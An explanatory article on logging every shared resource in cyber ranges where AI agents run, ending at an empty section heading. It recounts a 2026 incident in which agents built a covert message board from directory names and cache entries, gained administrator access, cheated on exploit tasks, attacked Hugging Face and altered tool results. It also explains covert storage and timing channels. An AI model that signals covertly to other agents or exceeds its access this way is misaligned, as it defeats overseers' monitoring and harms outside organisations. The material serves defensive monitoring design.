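# Recording every shared resource in a cyber range for AI agents

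## What is a cyber range for AI agents, and what has to be recorded in it?

A cyber range is a closed network of real or simulated machines in which people practise attacking and defending computer systems. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US standards institute, describes ranges as a safe and legal place to gain hands-on skills and test products, and allows for a mix of physical and virtual parts. ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025), from a European cybersecurity association, uses a wider definition that includes an organisation's systems, the simulated attacks and users, and any outside services those systems depend on. These outside services are easy to overlook, and they cause much of the difficulty in recording a range.

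An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. In a cyber range for AI agents, the agent replaces the human trainee. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight such ranges, with 156 internal hosts in total, to measure how far agents can break into company-like networks on their own. A range can also run many copies of one model at once. To study whether the copies spread from machine to machine, pass each other information or divide up work, researchers need records of every place where one copy could leave something for another to find.

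### The parts of a range

A replica is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and sandbox. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's commands run, which limits the damage a mistake or an attack can do elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the institute's open-source testing framework, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox with the model and sends commands in. Liu and colleagues instead run the whole agent program, such as Codex or Claude Code, inside an isolated container. In both designs the framework can keep a transcript, a record of the replica's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs.

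The replicas attack target networks, which in AgentCyberRange have between 15 and 23 hosts each. Of the 156 hosts across these networks, 43 lie on an attack path and the other 113 are decoys.

They also need supporting services. A package repository distributes software. A name server translates machine names into network addresses. A web cache keeps copies of web pages so that a replica can read them without a direct internet connection. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a research environment with most of these parts. Each run had its own container, the containers fetched packages from an internal mirror rather than from public registries, and some workloads could read internet content through a cache.

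An orchestrator starts the replicas, deploys the targets and cleans up afterwards. A grader decides whether a replica succeeded. Liu and colleagues wrote a grader that looks for a marker file in the temporary directory of each compromised host, or in the administrator's directory if the task requires full control. They give each trial its own copy of the targets. If two replicas attacked the same copy, for example, the second could find the first one's marker and learn that the host had already been compromised.

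### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls memory, disks, network devices and running programs. When a program opens a file, sends data or starts another program, it makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. Programs have few other ways to affect anything outside their own memory, so system calls are a natural place to record what programs do.

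The two common kinds of sandbox are containers and virtual machines. A container is one or more ordinary processes that the kernel isolates from everything else on the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel and complete operating system. A program called a hypervisor supplies its virtual processors, memory and devices.

Because of this difference, virtual machines are safer than containers but take more work to record. According to CyberDefenders' *Containerization*, a glossary entry from a security training company, an attacker who escapes from a container reaches the host and every neighbouring container, whereas an attacker in a virtual machine would first have to defeat the hypervisor. OpenAI now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for its high-risk model code. A single recorder in the host's kernel can cover ten containers because they all share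 that kernel, but ten virtual machines have separate kernels and need a recorder for each. The hypervisor handles their disk blocks, memory and network packets, but has no ready-made list of which program opened which file.

Encryption creates a similar conflict. An encrypted connection scrambles data so that only the two ends can read it. Anyone who copies the traffic in between can see the addresses, times and amount of data, but not the contents.

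### Why separate sandboxes do not make replicas independent

Inspect gives each sample, meaning one test item, its own sandbox instance. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the framework's documentation, says that samples therefore do not interfere with each other's sandboxes. This does not cover whatever the sandboxes connect to. The same documentation gives an example in which two containers without network access mount one storage volume, so a file that the first writes there is available to the second. The designer shared that volume on purpose, but a supporting service can have the same effect without anyone having planned it.

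A package repository that keeps a copy of each package it fetches has a list of what its users have requested, and in some configurations any user can browse that list. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that agents in separate sandboxes could notice one another's package installations this way before any of them had sent a deliberate message. The agents later built a message board in the repository. The first contact did not require any sandbox to fail, because it came from agents using the same service for its normal purpose.

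Agents can also learn about each other through a shared resource that holds no text. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) monitored six software agents working together on one code repository and found that some lost time in retry cycles because they were competing for locks on the same files. A lock is a flag that lets one program use a file while others wait. An agent that has to wait learns that another agent is using the file, even though no agent sent it a message.

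The useful unit for planning is therefore the shared resource, which is anything that one replica can change and another can observe, directly or through a service. Examples include files in a common volume, cached packages, database rows, locks and a grader's marker files. Security engineers have a method for finding all of them, called the shared resource matrix.

### The design goal

The goal for a range that is meant to show spread or coordination is as follows:

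*Each change to a shared resource, and each observation of a shared resource, leaves a record that gives the replica, the time and the content.*

Each of the three fields can go wrong separately.

The record has to identify which replica used a service, through something that belongs to that replica only, such as a separate credential or a network address that no other replica can use. Services usually identify users by account, but several users may share one. OpenAI had many research workloads use the same credential for its package repository, which was convenient, but with a shared credential, the account name in the repository's log could refer to any of them.

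The time of each event matters mainly because it shows the order of events. If two machines' clocks differ by two seconds, a replica can appear to read a file one second before another replica wrote it, and an analyst who trusts the clocks would rule out an exchange that took place.

The record has to include file names, directory names and web addresses as well as file contents, because an agent can put a message in any of them. It also has to include failed requests. Two replicas could agree that the absence of a certain file means "no", and the only trace of the second replica learning the answer would then be a request that ended in an error.

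A single request can also be both a change and an observation. When a replica requests a new package from a caching repository, it observes the reply and adds an entry to the cache that others may be able to read. A system that classifies requests as reads or writes by their form would record this one as a read and miss the change.

### Why a record of changes is not enough

A cyber range has to record reads as well as changes, because a change by itself is ambiguous. This makes the record much larger, since programs usually read far more often than they write. If a replica saves a file named "notes" in a shared folder, it may be keeping a reminder for itself, testing whether the folder accepts files, or leaving a message. OpenAI found all of these in its own training runs. In the cases it describes, agents often wrote notes into shared infrastructure as external memory or to test a system.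 Other agents later came across the notes, and some inferred that they were not alone and could use the service to collaborate.

In such a case, the note became a means of communication only when somebody else read it, whatever the writer's purpose at the time of writing. A log of changes would have been identical if nobody had read the note. A write–read pair shows the exchange by matching one replica's recorded change to another's recorded observation of it. The pair also gives the direction, the delay and the number of readers.

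Reading can leave indirect traces, such as a reply from the second replica or its sudden use of the first one's method. A reply that quotes the note is good evidence that the second replica read it. A shared method is much weaker evidence, because replicas are copies of one model, and copies with similar tasks and tools can be expected to hit on similar ideas without any contact. A replica that reads a note, learns something from it and writes nothing back would not appear in the change log at all.

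A matched pair shows that the content reached the second replica's sandbox, but not that the replica used it. To find out whether it did, an analyst has to read the transcript and check what the replica did next.

### An illustrative range

A small invented range will serve as the running example. It contains:

- 20 replicas of one model, each in its own virtual machine, with replicas 1 to 10 on the first physical host and replicas 11 to 20 on the second;
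- one package repository, which accepts uploads as well as downloads, and one name server, both in virtual machines on the first host;
- one target database, in a virtual machine on the second host, which all the replicas attack;
- an orchestrator, a grader and the agent framework on a separate machine, from which the framework sends commands into the sandboxes.

The run has 20 replicas and lasts 72 hours, for a total of 1,440 replica-hours. The replicas have no official way to contact each other, but each could leave something for any of the other 19 through any of three services. That makes 380 ordered pairs of writer and reader, and 1,140 possible routes, not counting less obvious ones such as the processor time that machines on the same host compete for.

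The 1,140 routes are too many to check one by one, but they all pass through three services and two hosts, which are few enough to fit with recorders.

### Three layers of records and a separate collector

Suppose replica 4 uploads a small package to the repository in hour 10, and replica 17 downloads it in hour 31. Records of this exchange can come from three layers.

At the network layer, packet capture copies the traffic passing a chosen point. The virtual switches, the software inside each host that connects its virtual machines, are sensible capture points here. A capture on the physical cable between the hosts would include replica 17's download but miss replica 4's upload, which never leaves the first host. If the connections are encrypted and the range operators do not hold the keys, they can see only that two transfers of similar size took place, when they happened, and their endpoints.

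The host layer covers what happens inside each virtual machine. The host audit log is the operating system's record of selected system calls, logins and changes. Kernel tracing runs small programs inside the kernel, often using eBPF, to report process, file and network events. These records can show that a particular program on replica 4's machine opened a particular file and then connected to the repository. Zheng and colleagues chose to observe agents at the kernel and the network because agent frameworks change quickly, whereas every action has to cross one of those two boundaries. Their tool, AgentSight, also attaches to the encryption library on the agent's machine, where it can copy data before encryption or after decryption.

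The service layer consists of the logs that the repository, the name server and the database keep of the requests they receive. A service has to decrypt a request to answer it, so its log can contain the path, the account and the content in readable form. The repository's log is also the only one that can record both replica 4's upload and replica 17's download, though whether it does depends on the software and its settings.

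Existing ranges do not always have all three. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* lists the choice between host logs and full packet capture among the ways platforms differ. One of the two may well be enough for training people, but not for the design goal above, because packet capture does not reveal the content of encrypted traffic, and a host log may show that a program connected to the repository without showing what came back.

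Transcripts supplement the layers with the only record of a replica's stated reasoning, but they are a poor substitute for the other records. When a replica runs a script, the transcript may contain only the command that started it, and not the files the script opens or the services it contacts. Zheng and colleagues make this objection to framework-level logging in general. Transcripts can also be missing command output. Inspect's built-in sandboxes, for example, keep only the last part of any output above a limit, 10 MB by default, and raise no error when they cut the rest.

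All these records should go immediately to a separate collector, a machine outside the range's network that no replica can reach. A replica that gains administrator rights in its own virtual machine, which is likely in a range built for attacks, can delete the logs there. *Heimdall*, the security vendor Straiker's description of its own sandbox, follows the same principle by keeping the credentials for the authoritative evidence store off the machine that runs the agent. Replicas should also be unable to read the collector, because otherwise they could observe every recorded action of every other replica, and the recording system would itself be the largest shared resource in the range.

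## What did the records show when OpenAI's agents built a message board in 2026?

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment left notes for one another in a shared package repository. In July they used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not built the environment to study communication between agents and did not expect any. The case therefore gives a fair idea of how much a system's ordinary telemetry (its automatic records) preserves when replicas start to coordinate.

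The repository ran on Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI traces the first message to May 12, when an agent in a training run could not complete its task because it had no way to reach a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and saved a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents probing the repository found notes like this one and added their own. The credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them save files, so they did not have to break into anything.

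A much larger exchange followed in July, after OpenAI had replaced the repository with an empty one. From July 7, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board.

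By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were replicas of one internal research model, and the rest were replicas of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI trained the internal model during the weeks the earlier board existed, and thinks this made the model more likely to come up with using the repository for messages.

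### How the messages changed form

The notes from May were plain text inside files, so copying the files would also have copied the messages. By June 26, some agents were using property fields, which are labels that Artifactory lets users attach to a stored item. METR found this in a transcript from that day, in which an agent comes across a bulletin board made of these labels. Because a label is not part of the file it describes, a copy of the files alone could miss it.

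In the rebuilt repository, agents first wrote messages by requesting web pages that did not exist. An agent would request a discussion page on a software hosting site, giving the page an invented name that contained its message. The repository kept the name in its cache, where other agents could find it. Each of these messages was therefore sent as an ordinary read request.

The main board opened about five hours later and consisted of directory names. Any agent with permission to install packages could also create directories in one part of the cache and use their names as messages. The first was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Later writers kept the "zz" prefix. METR believes they did so because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these names at the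 top. A scanner that searched for messages inside files would have found nothing, since the directories could be empty.

Agents also used directory names to send files. They encoded a file as text, cut the text into pieces and created a directory for each piece, so one file could take up hundreds or thousands of entries. METR identified 5,855 files sent this way and decoded 4,489 of them. Most of the others had missing or corrupted pieces.

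When the board had grown so much that a listing of its top level reached 14 MB, some agents created inbox directories and asked others to put replies there. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents published cryptographic keys and began signing messages.

Agents showed little sign of changing the form of their messages to avoid detection. According to METR, the agent that started the main board did not know about the earlier one. While looking for a way to get useful code out of the repository, it created some directories as a test, and hours later it realised that other agents could see them.

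This history probably explains a discrepancy between the two reports. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while METR dates it to about 23:00. METR reports that the agent discovered it could create directories seven hours before it used one to ask for help. If the 16:01 entry was one of the agent's tests, both reports are right about the events, but OpenAI counted a test as a message. A test and a message would have looked much the same in a request log, since each would have appeared as a successful command to create a directory.

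### When OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's account includes five occasions on which its staff saw some part of this activity.

| Date (2026) | What drew attention | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team observed an agent at work | The agent was using the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no wider response |
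| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep, which is a search for open network services | An ExploitGym run was using the repository as a message board and as a route to other machines | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| July 4–5 | The repository failed under heavy use, and an alert followed | Agents had gained administrator access and installed their own add-ons | Staff took the repository offline, kept its storage and revoked credentials |
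| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | The requests came from an ExploitGym run | Staff began to stop the runs less than six hours later |
| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Staff told Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym and disabled 311 repositories used for messages |

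None of the automatic alerts was about the messages. The port sweep, the overload and the identity requests were side effects of what the agents were doing. Agents that only exchanged advice about their tasks, without scanning anything or overloading the service, might have set off no alerts.

After the alert of June 27, responders traced the port sweep to the message board. A week later, in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or its significance, and they treated the outage as a break-in. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the paths through which agents had become administrators and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. But agents could still create directories, and the new board appeared within three days of the rebuilt repository going online.

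### Records that nobody read or passed on

Much of the evidence that could have stopped the incident already existed while it was going on, most clearly in the transcripts. Agents described the board openly in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts, and one wrote "We've found other agents!" on discovering it. OpenAI had software that monitored chains of thought, but had mainly applied it to internal coding work and not to research runs. Apparently, neither a person nor a program was checking these transcripts for such evidence.

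In May and June, by contrast, people did see the board but didn't pass the information on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to a faster response. More recording would not have helped in either situation. Someone needed to read the transcripts, and the responders of June 27 needed a rule that communication between supposedly isolated agents was a reason to stop a run.

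The records that did not exist, or that nobody could use, mattered mainly afterwards, when investigators tried to work out who had done what.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that uses language models to sort through security telemetry. Several related signals revealed the compromise. The company then used other language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

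Its later technical timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attacker had used. The total is a minimum because actions that left nothing in those logs would be missing.

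The daily figures agree with the evidence from inside OpenAI. noze's summary of the timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, lists 3,779 actions for July 9, 1,135 for July 10, 7,677 for July 11, 3,892 for July 12 and 1,130 for July 13. Traffic on the message board also peaked on July 11. The two counts come from different machines and investigators, so the match is good evidence that both are right about the general course of events.

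At first neither company knew that it was seeing only part of a larger incident. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders examined an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files, and found Hugging Face credentials there. When they sent these to Hugging Face, the company replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's repository and the same storage account.

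A credential, a machine name and an account name linked the investigations. Both companies had kept all three in full. If either had stored only a summary, such as "attacker used an external storage service", connecting the investigations would have been much harder.

The investigators still disagree about the motive. Hugging Face believes the attacker wanted to steal the test solutions, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's best argument is that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of opening the board they had worked out how to compute the secret string that each task required as proof of success. They did not submit it because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way. Hugging Face could hardly have known this from the sandbox logs. But better records have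 not produced full agreement either, since OpenAI also had the transcripts and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

The number of attackers was also hard to see from outside. The passage Schneier quotes refers to "the agent" in the singular, but METR, which had access to the transcripts, counted about 700.

### The data inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They worked mainly from a set of transcripts and a bulk copy of the part of the cache that held the main board.

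OpenAI made the dump on July 20. It contained about 20 million files and directories, about 1.2 million of which had names beginning with "zz". About 87% of these were pieces of files. After METR put the pieces together, it had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. It believes a few thousand more messages remain among the entries it could not classify.

The other 18.8 million entries did not look like deliberate communication. From a sample, METR estimates that more than 90% of them came from agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks, for example by asking the repository for web addresses related to the tests, and that less than 5% came from legitimate use. Other agents could read these entries too, so a designer who recorded only deliberate messages would leave out most of what the agents could observe about one another.

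The transcripts' coverage depended heavily on how OpenAI selected them. It first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's domain or to particular vulnerabilities. OpenAI later calculated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, it searched instead for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the board's location followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the combined total to about 1,300. METR concluded from a sample of messages that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of them.

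The second search worked better because it started from the shared resource. Any agent that used the board had to name its location, whatever its purpose. The first search depended on investigators guessing correctly which words an agent involved in the attack would use.

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, far too many for three people to read in six days. METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage credits. These agents made mistakes that took some time to find, and one left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure. METR also could not rule out that the agents had misled it, since the same model had taken part in the incident.

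### What was missing

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct those times with the computing power and days available. It looked up exact times for 20 actions at METR's request, so the information must have existed, but not in a form that anyone could use for 1,300 transcripts. METR had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.

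Container resets also occasionally returned a sandbox to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of the agent's transcript and the agent's memory of it. The messages stayed on the board because the board was on another machine. One agent later found messages it had evidently written and remarked in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. METR estimates that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had discovered the board. The resets would not have affected a log kept by the repository.

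Some transcripts also end too early. METR traced one message to a background script that an agent had started, but the script posted it about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. METR thinks the rest of the transcript is probably missing. The agent may instead have finished while its container kept running, in which case even a complete transcript would not contain the message.

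Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but could not find out which. An orchestrator normally has the time and reason available when it stops a run, so a log of its actions might have identified the cause in minutes. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the attack slowed because the agents stopped pursuing it or because most of them were no longer running.

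The dump was a snapshot of the entries that still existed on July 20, with their times, but it did not show who had read them. The agents had chosen their own names in the messages, and METR was unsure at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. METR identified writers and readers by searching the transcripts.

A snapshot also cannot show what somebody removed before it was taken. Agents had administrator access to the repository by the time OpenAI made the copy. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages and no successful ones, and it considers major changes unlikely, but it could not rule them out. (The transcripts had a similar weakness, since agents had altered some of the tool results in about 7% of them.)

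A complete log of requests would have prevented most of these problems. OpenAI's timeline gives the exact minute and response code for some requests, which suggests that OpenAI had such logs for at least part of the period. METR does not list these logs among its main sources.

Besides property fields and invented pages, agents communicated through at least one other part of the cache. They also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. METR finds this plausible but did not check it carefully. Even a complete copy of the repository would not contain what the agents exchanged on other companies' servers.

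The replacement repository started empty, and METR saw only one transcript from before July. OpenAI kept the old repository's storage, so the board's earlier messages may well survive, but no one has independently analyzed them.

### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

OpenAI's largest change was to extend its chain-of-thought monitoring of transcripts to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something of concern, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the staff who are paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

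Other changes affect the network and host records. OpenAI is introducing a minimum level of monitoring for all its research environments, covering identity systems, networks and the software that manages machines. It is adding sensors on hosts to detect programs that gain extra privileges or behave unusually. It is also placing decoys, called tripwires, that no legitimate program should touch, and running automated probes to check that its controls work. Its new response plan treats unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as a possible reason to escalate.

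OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has tested this, but the timing makes it plausible. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. A day earlier, they had already been writing about the main board in their reasoning for more than 29 hours.

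OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no figures on how often the monitors miss such behaviour or raise false alarms. Alerts are also useful only if someone acts on them. On June 27 responders received an alert and found the message board, but the run continued. The new rule that staff should pause anything they cannot explain within 30 minutes may therefore matter more than the monitors.

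OpenAI does not mention a log of what each agent wrote to and read from a shared service. This may be reasonable for OpenAI, which wants to detect and stop coordination between agents and has removed Artifactory from the environment. A range meant for studying coordination has to let it happen, so it cannot use the same solution.

### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI also had an incident that month, with much less evidence of communication. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. The institute's technical paper, as quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), dates the activity to July 25–28 and covers 122 attempts at two challenges. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, apparently without success.

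Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute noticed "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems on July 28, the last day of the evaluation. The institute investigated and found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, attributing 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. As at OpenAI, the first sign was a side effect, here the network traffic.

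METR notes that people have reported improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, and links to the institute's report. It is doubtful whether this counts as a second case of agents sharing information, because the published totals count actions against outsiders and do not show that any run read something another run had left.

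## How can designers list every resource that replicas could share?

The agents in OpenAI's repository passed messages through directory names, property fields and requests for pages that did not exist. A designer who listed only files and chat services would have missed all three. To cover such channels before a run starts, the designer needs a procedure based on what the software can do, because guesses about what agents will try are likely to miss some. Computer scientists developed such procedures in the 1970s and 1980s for the related problem of stopping programs from leaking secrets on shared machines.

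### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as saving the data in the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services, because the owner has to receive a copy.

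In another of his examples, the confined program needs only permission to read a file. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program can therefore send one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can receive the bit by trying to open the same file for writing and checking for an error. With three files, the two programs can exchange any number of bits. One file carries the data, and the other two show each program when the other is ready. In the last example, the confined program switches between heavy computation and heavy disk use, and another program measures how fast the machine is running.

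A program that never calls another program cannot leak anything, but Lampson considered this restriction impractical because even opening a file requires a call to the operating system. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a moderately complex system.

A range for studying coordination has a different aim, since its designer mostly wants to leave the channels open and record their use. It also has more possible senders, because any of the 20 replicas in the illustrative range may send or receive, while Lampson's leak runs from one program to one owner. But the designer still starts by listing the shared resources.

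### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), turned the search for leaks into a table that a designer fills in cell by cell. The designer can work from a plain-English description of the system, a formal specification or the source code. The steps are as follows:

1. List every attribute of every shared resource, one to a row. An attribute is a single property, such as a file's contents, its size or whether it has a lock on it. Two programs may be able to see different attributes of the same file, so each attribute gets its own row.
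2. List every operation that a program can perform, one to a column.
3. Write M in a cell if the operation can modify the attribute, and R if it can reference it, meaning that the operation's result depends on the attribute. A cell can hold both.
4. Add the indirect references, a step called transitive closure.
5. Take the rows that contain both an M and an R, and test whether each could serve as a channel.

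In step 3, words such as "set" and "replace" in a description indicate an M, while "checks" and "if" indicate an R. The "if" is easy to overlook in an instruction such as "if the file is unlocked, lock it", which references the lock as well as changing it. A program that tries this operation can tell from the outcome whether another program holds the lock.

For step 4, Kemmerer gives the example of a login operation that reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. A second operation reads only the list, but it may still reveal something about the passwords if they affect how login updates the list. In general, if operation A references an attribute that operation B modifies, A also gets an R for everything that B references. The designer, or a short program, repeats this until no new R appears.

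A storage channel, in which one party changes stored state and another observes it, has to meet four conditions in step 5:

- the sender and the receiver both have access to the attribute;
- the sender can make it change;
- the receiver can detect the change;
- the two have some way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order.

Kemmerer applied the method to the design of a secure network front end. The fastest channel he found could carry 5,000 bits per second, and a typical one could carry 20. The designers then changed the system to block the channels or slow them down.

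In the last step, Kemmerer drops a candidate if the two programs already have a permitted way to communicate. A range designer has to keep it, because an ordinary shared folder needs recording as much as a hidden channel does. The fourth condition, that there be a way to start and order an exchange, is also too strict. Kemmerer says that finding one takes imagination and insight into the system, and a designer may fail where an agent succeeds. OpenAI's agents could also notice one another's package installations before they had agreed on anything. An attribute that meets the other three conditions should therefore count as a shared resource.

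### A matrix for the illustrative range

Suppose that an upload to the repository in the illustrative range stores a file at a given path, creates any missing directories, and fails if the path already holds a file. A replica can also create an empty directory, attach a text property to a directory, and list a directory's entries with their properties. If a replica requests a package that the repository lacks, the repository fetches it from an archive that the operators run and keeps a copy, which appears in later listings. The name server keeps recent answers in its own cache.

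| Attribute | Upload a file | Create a directory | Set a property | Download a package | List a directory | Look up a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | M | | | R | | |
| Directory names | R, M | R, M | R | R | R | |
| Object properties | | | M | | R | |
| Presence in the repository's cache | | | | R, M | R | |
| Free disk space | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | | |
| Error responses from the repository | R, M | R, M | R | R | R | |
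| Name-server cache entries | | | | R, M | | R, M |
| Response time | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M |

The target database would need its own rows for tables, accounts and locks.

Every row has both an M and an R, so every row is a candidate. Downloading a package also puts marks in the name-server row, which a designer who had read only the repository's manual would probably miss. The repository has to look up the archive's address to reach it, and this can add an entry to the name server's cache. A replica that later looks up the same address can see how much of the entry's lifetime remains and estimate when it was added.

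Error responses have a row because one replica can affect whether another's request fails, for example by taking a file name first. Kemmerer added a row for the results of operations to his example only when he rewrote it as a formal specification, because the English version had not mentioned them.

Free disk space has long been known as a covert channel. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting about an experimental secure kernel, soon after he had proved mathematically that it satisfied its security model. The kernel's designer explained how one program could signal to another by using up the disk quota. The proof was about access to data, but a program can detect that a disk is full without accessing any data.

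Applying the closure to every row except response time adds 17 Rs to the 20 already there. One of the new Rs is for free disk space under "List a directory". Suppose replica 9 uploads a result file every hour. Replica 4 fills the disk, the next upload fails, and replica 17 lists the directory and sees that a file is missing. Replica 17 has received a signal from replica 4 without uploading anything or testing the disk. An analyst who matched only direct writes to direct reads would miss that signal.

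If the closure includes response time, every cell in the matrix gets an R, because any operation can slow down any other. This is formally correct but useless for planning, so it makes sense to treat the response-time row separately.

Some of the 17 additions are also false leads. The rule adds an R for file contents under "Look up a name", because a download references file contents and can change the name server's cache. In practice, a package's contents don't affect whether the repository looks up the archive. Only a person who understands the system, or an experiment, can remove such entries. Automatic tools that trace the flow of information through a specification have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, mentions a program of about twenty lines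 in which one tool reported 117 forbidden flows, all but one of them false.

### Finding the gaps in the records

Kemmerer wanted to know which channels exist. A range designer also needs to know which log would record each change and observation, and can add this to the matrix. Suppose that each replica has its own account, and that the repository's log records the account, time, request type, path and outcome. Suppose also that packet capture runs on the virtual switches, and that traffic to the repository is encrypted but name lookups are not.

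| Attribute | Record of each M | Record of each R |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | Repository log, with the stored file | Repository log |
| Directory names | Repository log | Repository log |
| Object properties | | Repository log |
| Presence in the repository's cache | Repository log | Repository log |
| Free disk space | Repository log, with file sizes | Repository log, for failed requests only |
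| Error responses from the repository | Repository log | Repository log |
| Name-server cache entries | Packet capture | Packet capture |
| Response time | | |

Three cells are empty. The log would show that replica 4 had set a property on a directory, but it would not include the property's text, which a later property could overwrite. File contents do not have this problem, because existing files in the repository cannot be replaced. The operators could probably fix the missing property text by changing what the service logs.

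The log only partly captures what replicas learn about free disk space. A failed upload shows that a replica found the disk full, but when a replica tests the disk and finds room, the log shows only an ordinary successful upload. Gligor describes this as a general difficulty with auditing, since the auditor often can't tell whether a successful operation was meant to change an attribute or observe it. He also notes that the audit formats of the time had no field for the attribute involved. In the range, the repository could record the remaining disk space with each request to show what the replica could have learned.

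The records in the name-server row don't always identify the replica responsible for a lookup. When the repository looks up the archive on a replica's behalf, the captured packet carries the repository's address. An analyst would have to find the replica by matching the lookup to a download request made at about the same time.

Both response-time cells are empty, and no change of log settings would fill them.

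### Storage channels, timing channels and mixtures

Kemmerer treats timing channels separately. In a timing channel, one party changes how long something takes and another measures it, so both need a clock or some other way to measure time.

In *An analysis of covert timing channels*, Wray (1991) questioned the division of covert channels into storage and timing channels, because some have features of both. A disk arm is the usual example. Its position is a form of stored state, because the arm stays where the last request left it, but another program discovers that position by timing its own requests. Gligor goes further, writing that there is no fundamental theoretical difference between the two kinds. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if its sender and receiver coordinate by a clock instead of a shared variable.

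Several rows of the matrix are mixtures in this sense. A replica can tell that the name server already had an answer from the remaining lifetime in the reply, or from how quickly the reply arrived. The operators might stop the repository from listing its cached packages, but a replica could still request a package and judge from the delay whether the repository already had it. The designer therefore needs to write down every way a replica could observe an attribute, including by delay, and keep the attribute's row even if one of those ways is closed.

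Wray also proposed a method for finding all channels with timing characteristics, and argued that designers could use it with Kemmerer's matrix to find every channel in a system. In practice, they would find every channel only if they had listed every attribute and every way of measuring time.

### Why contention leaves no useful record

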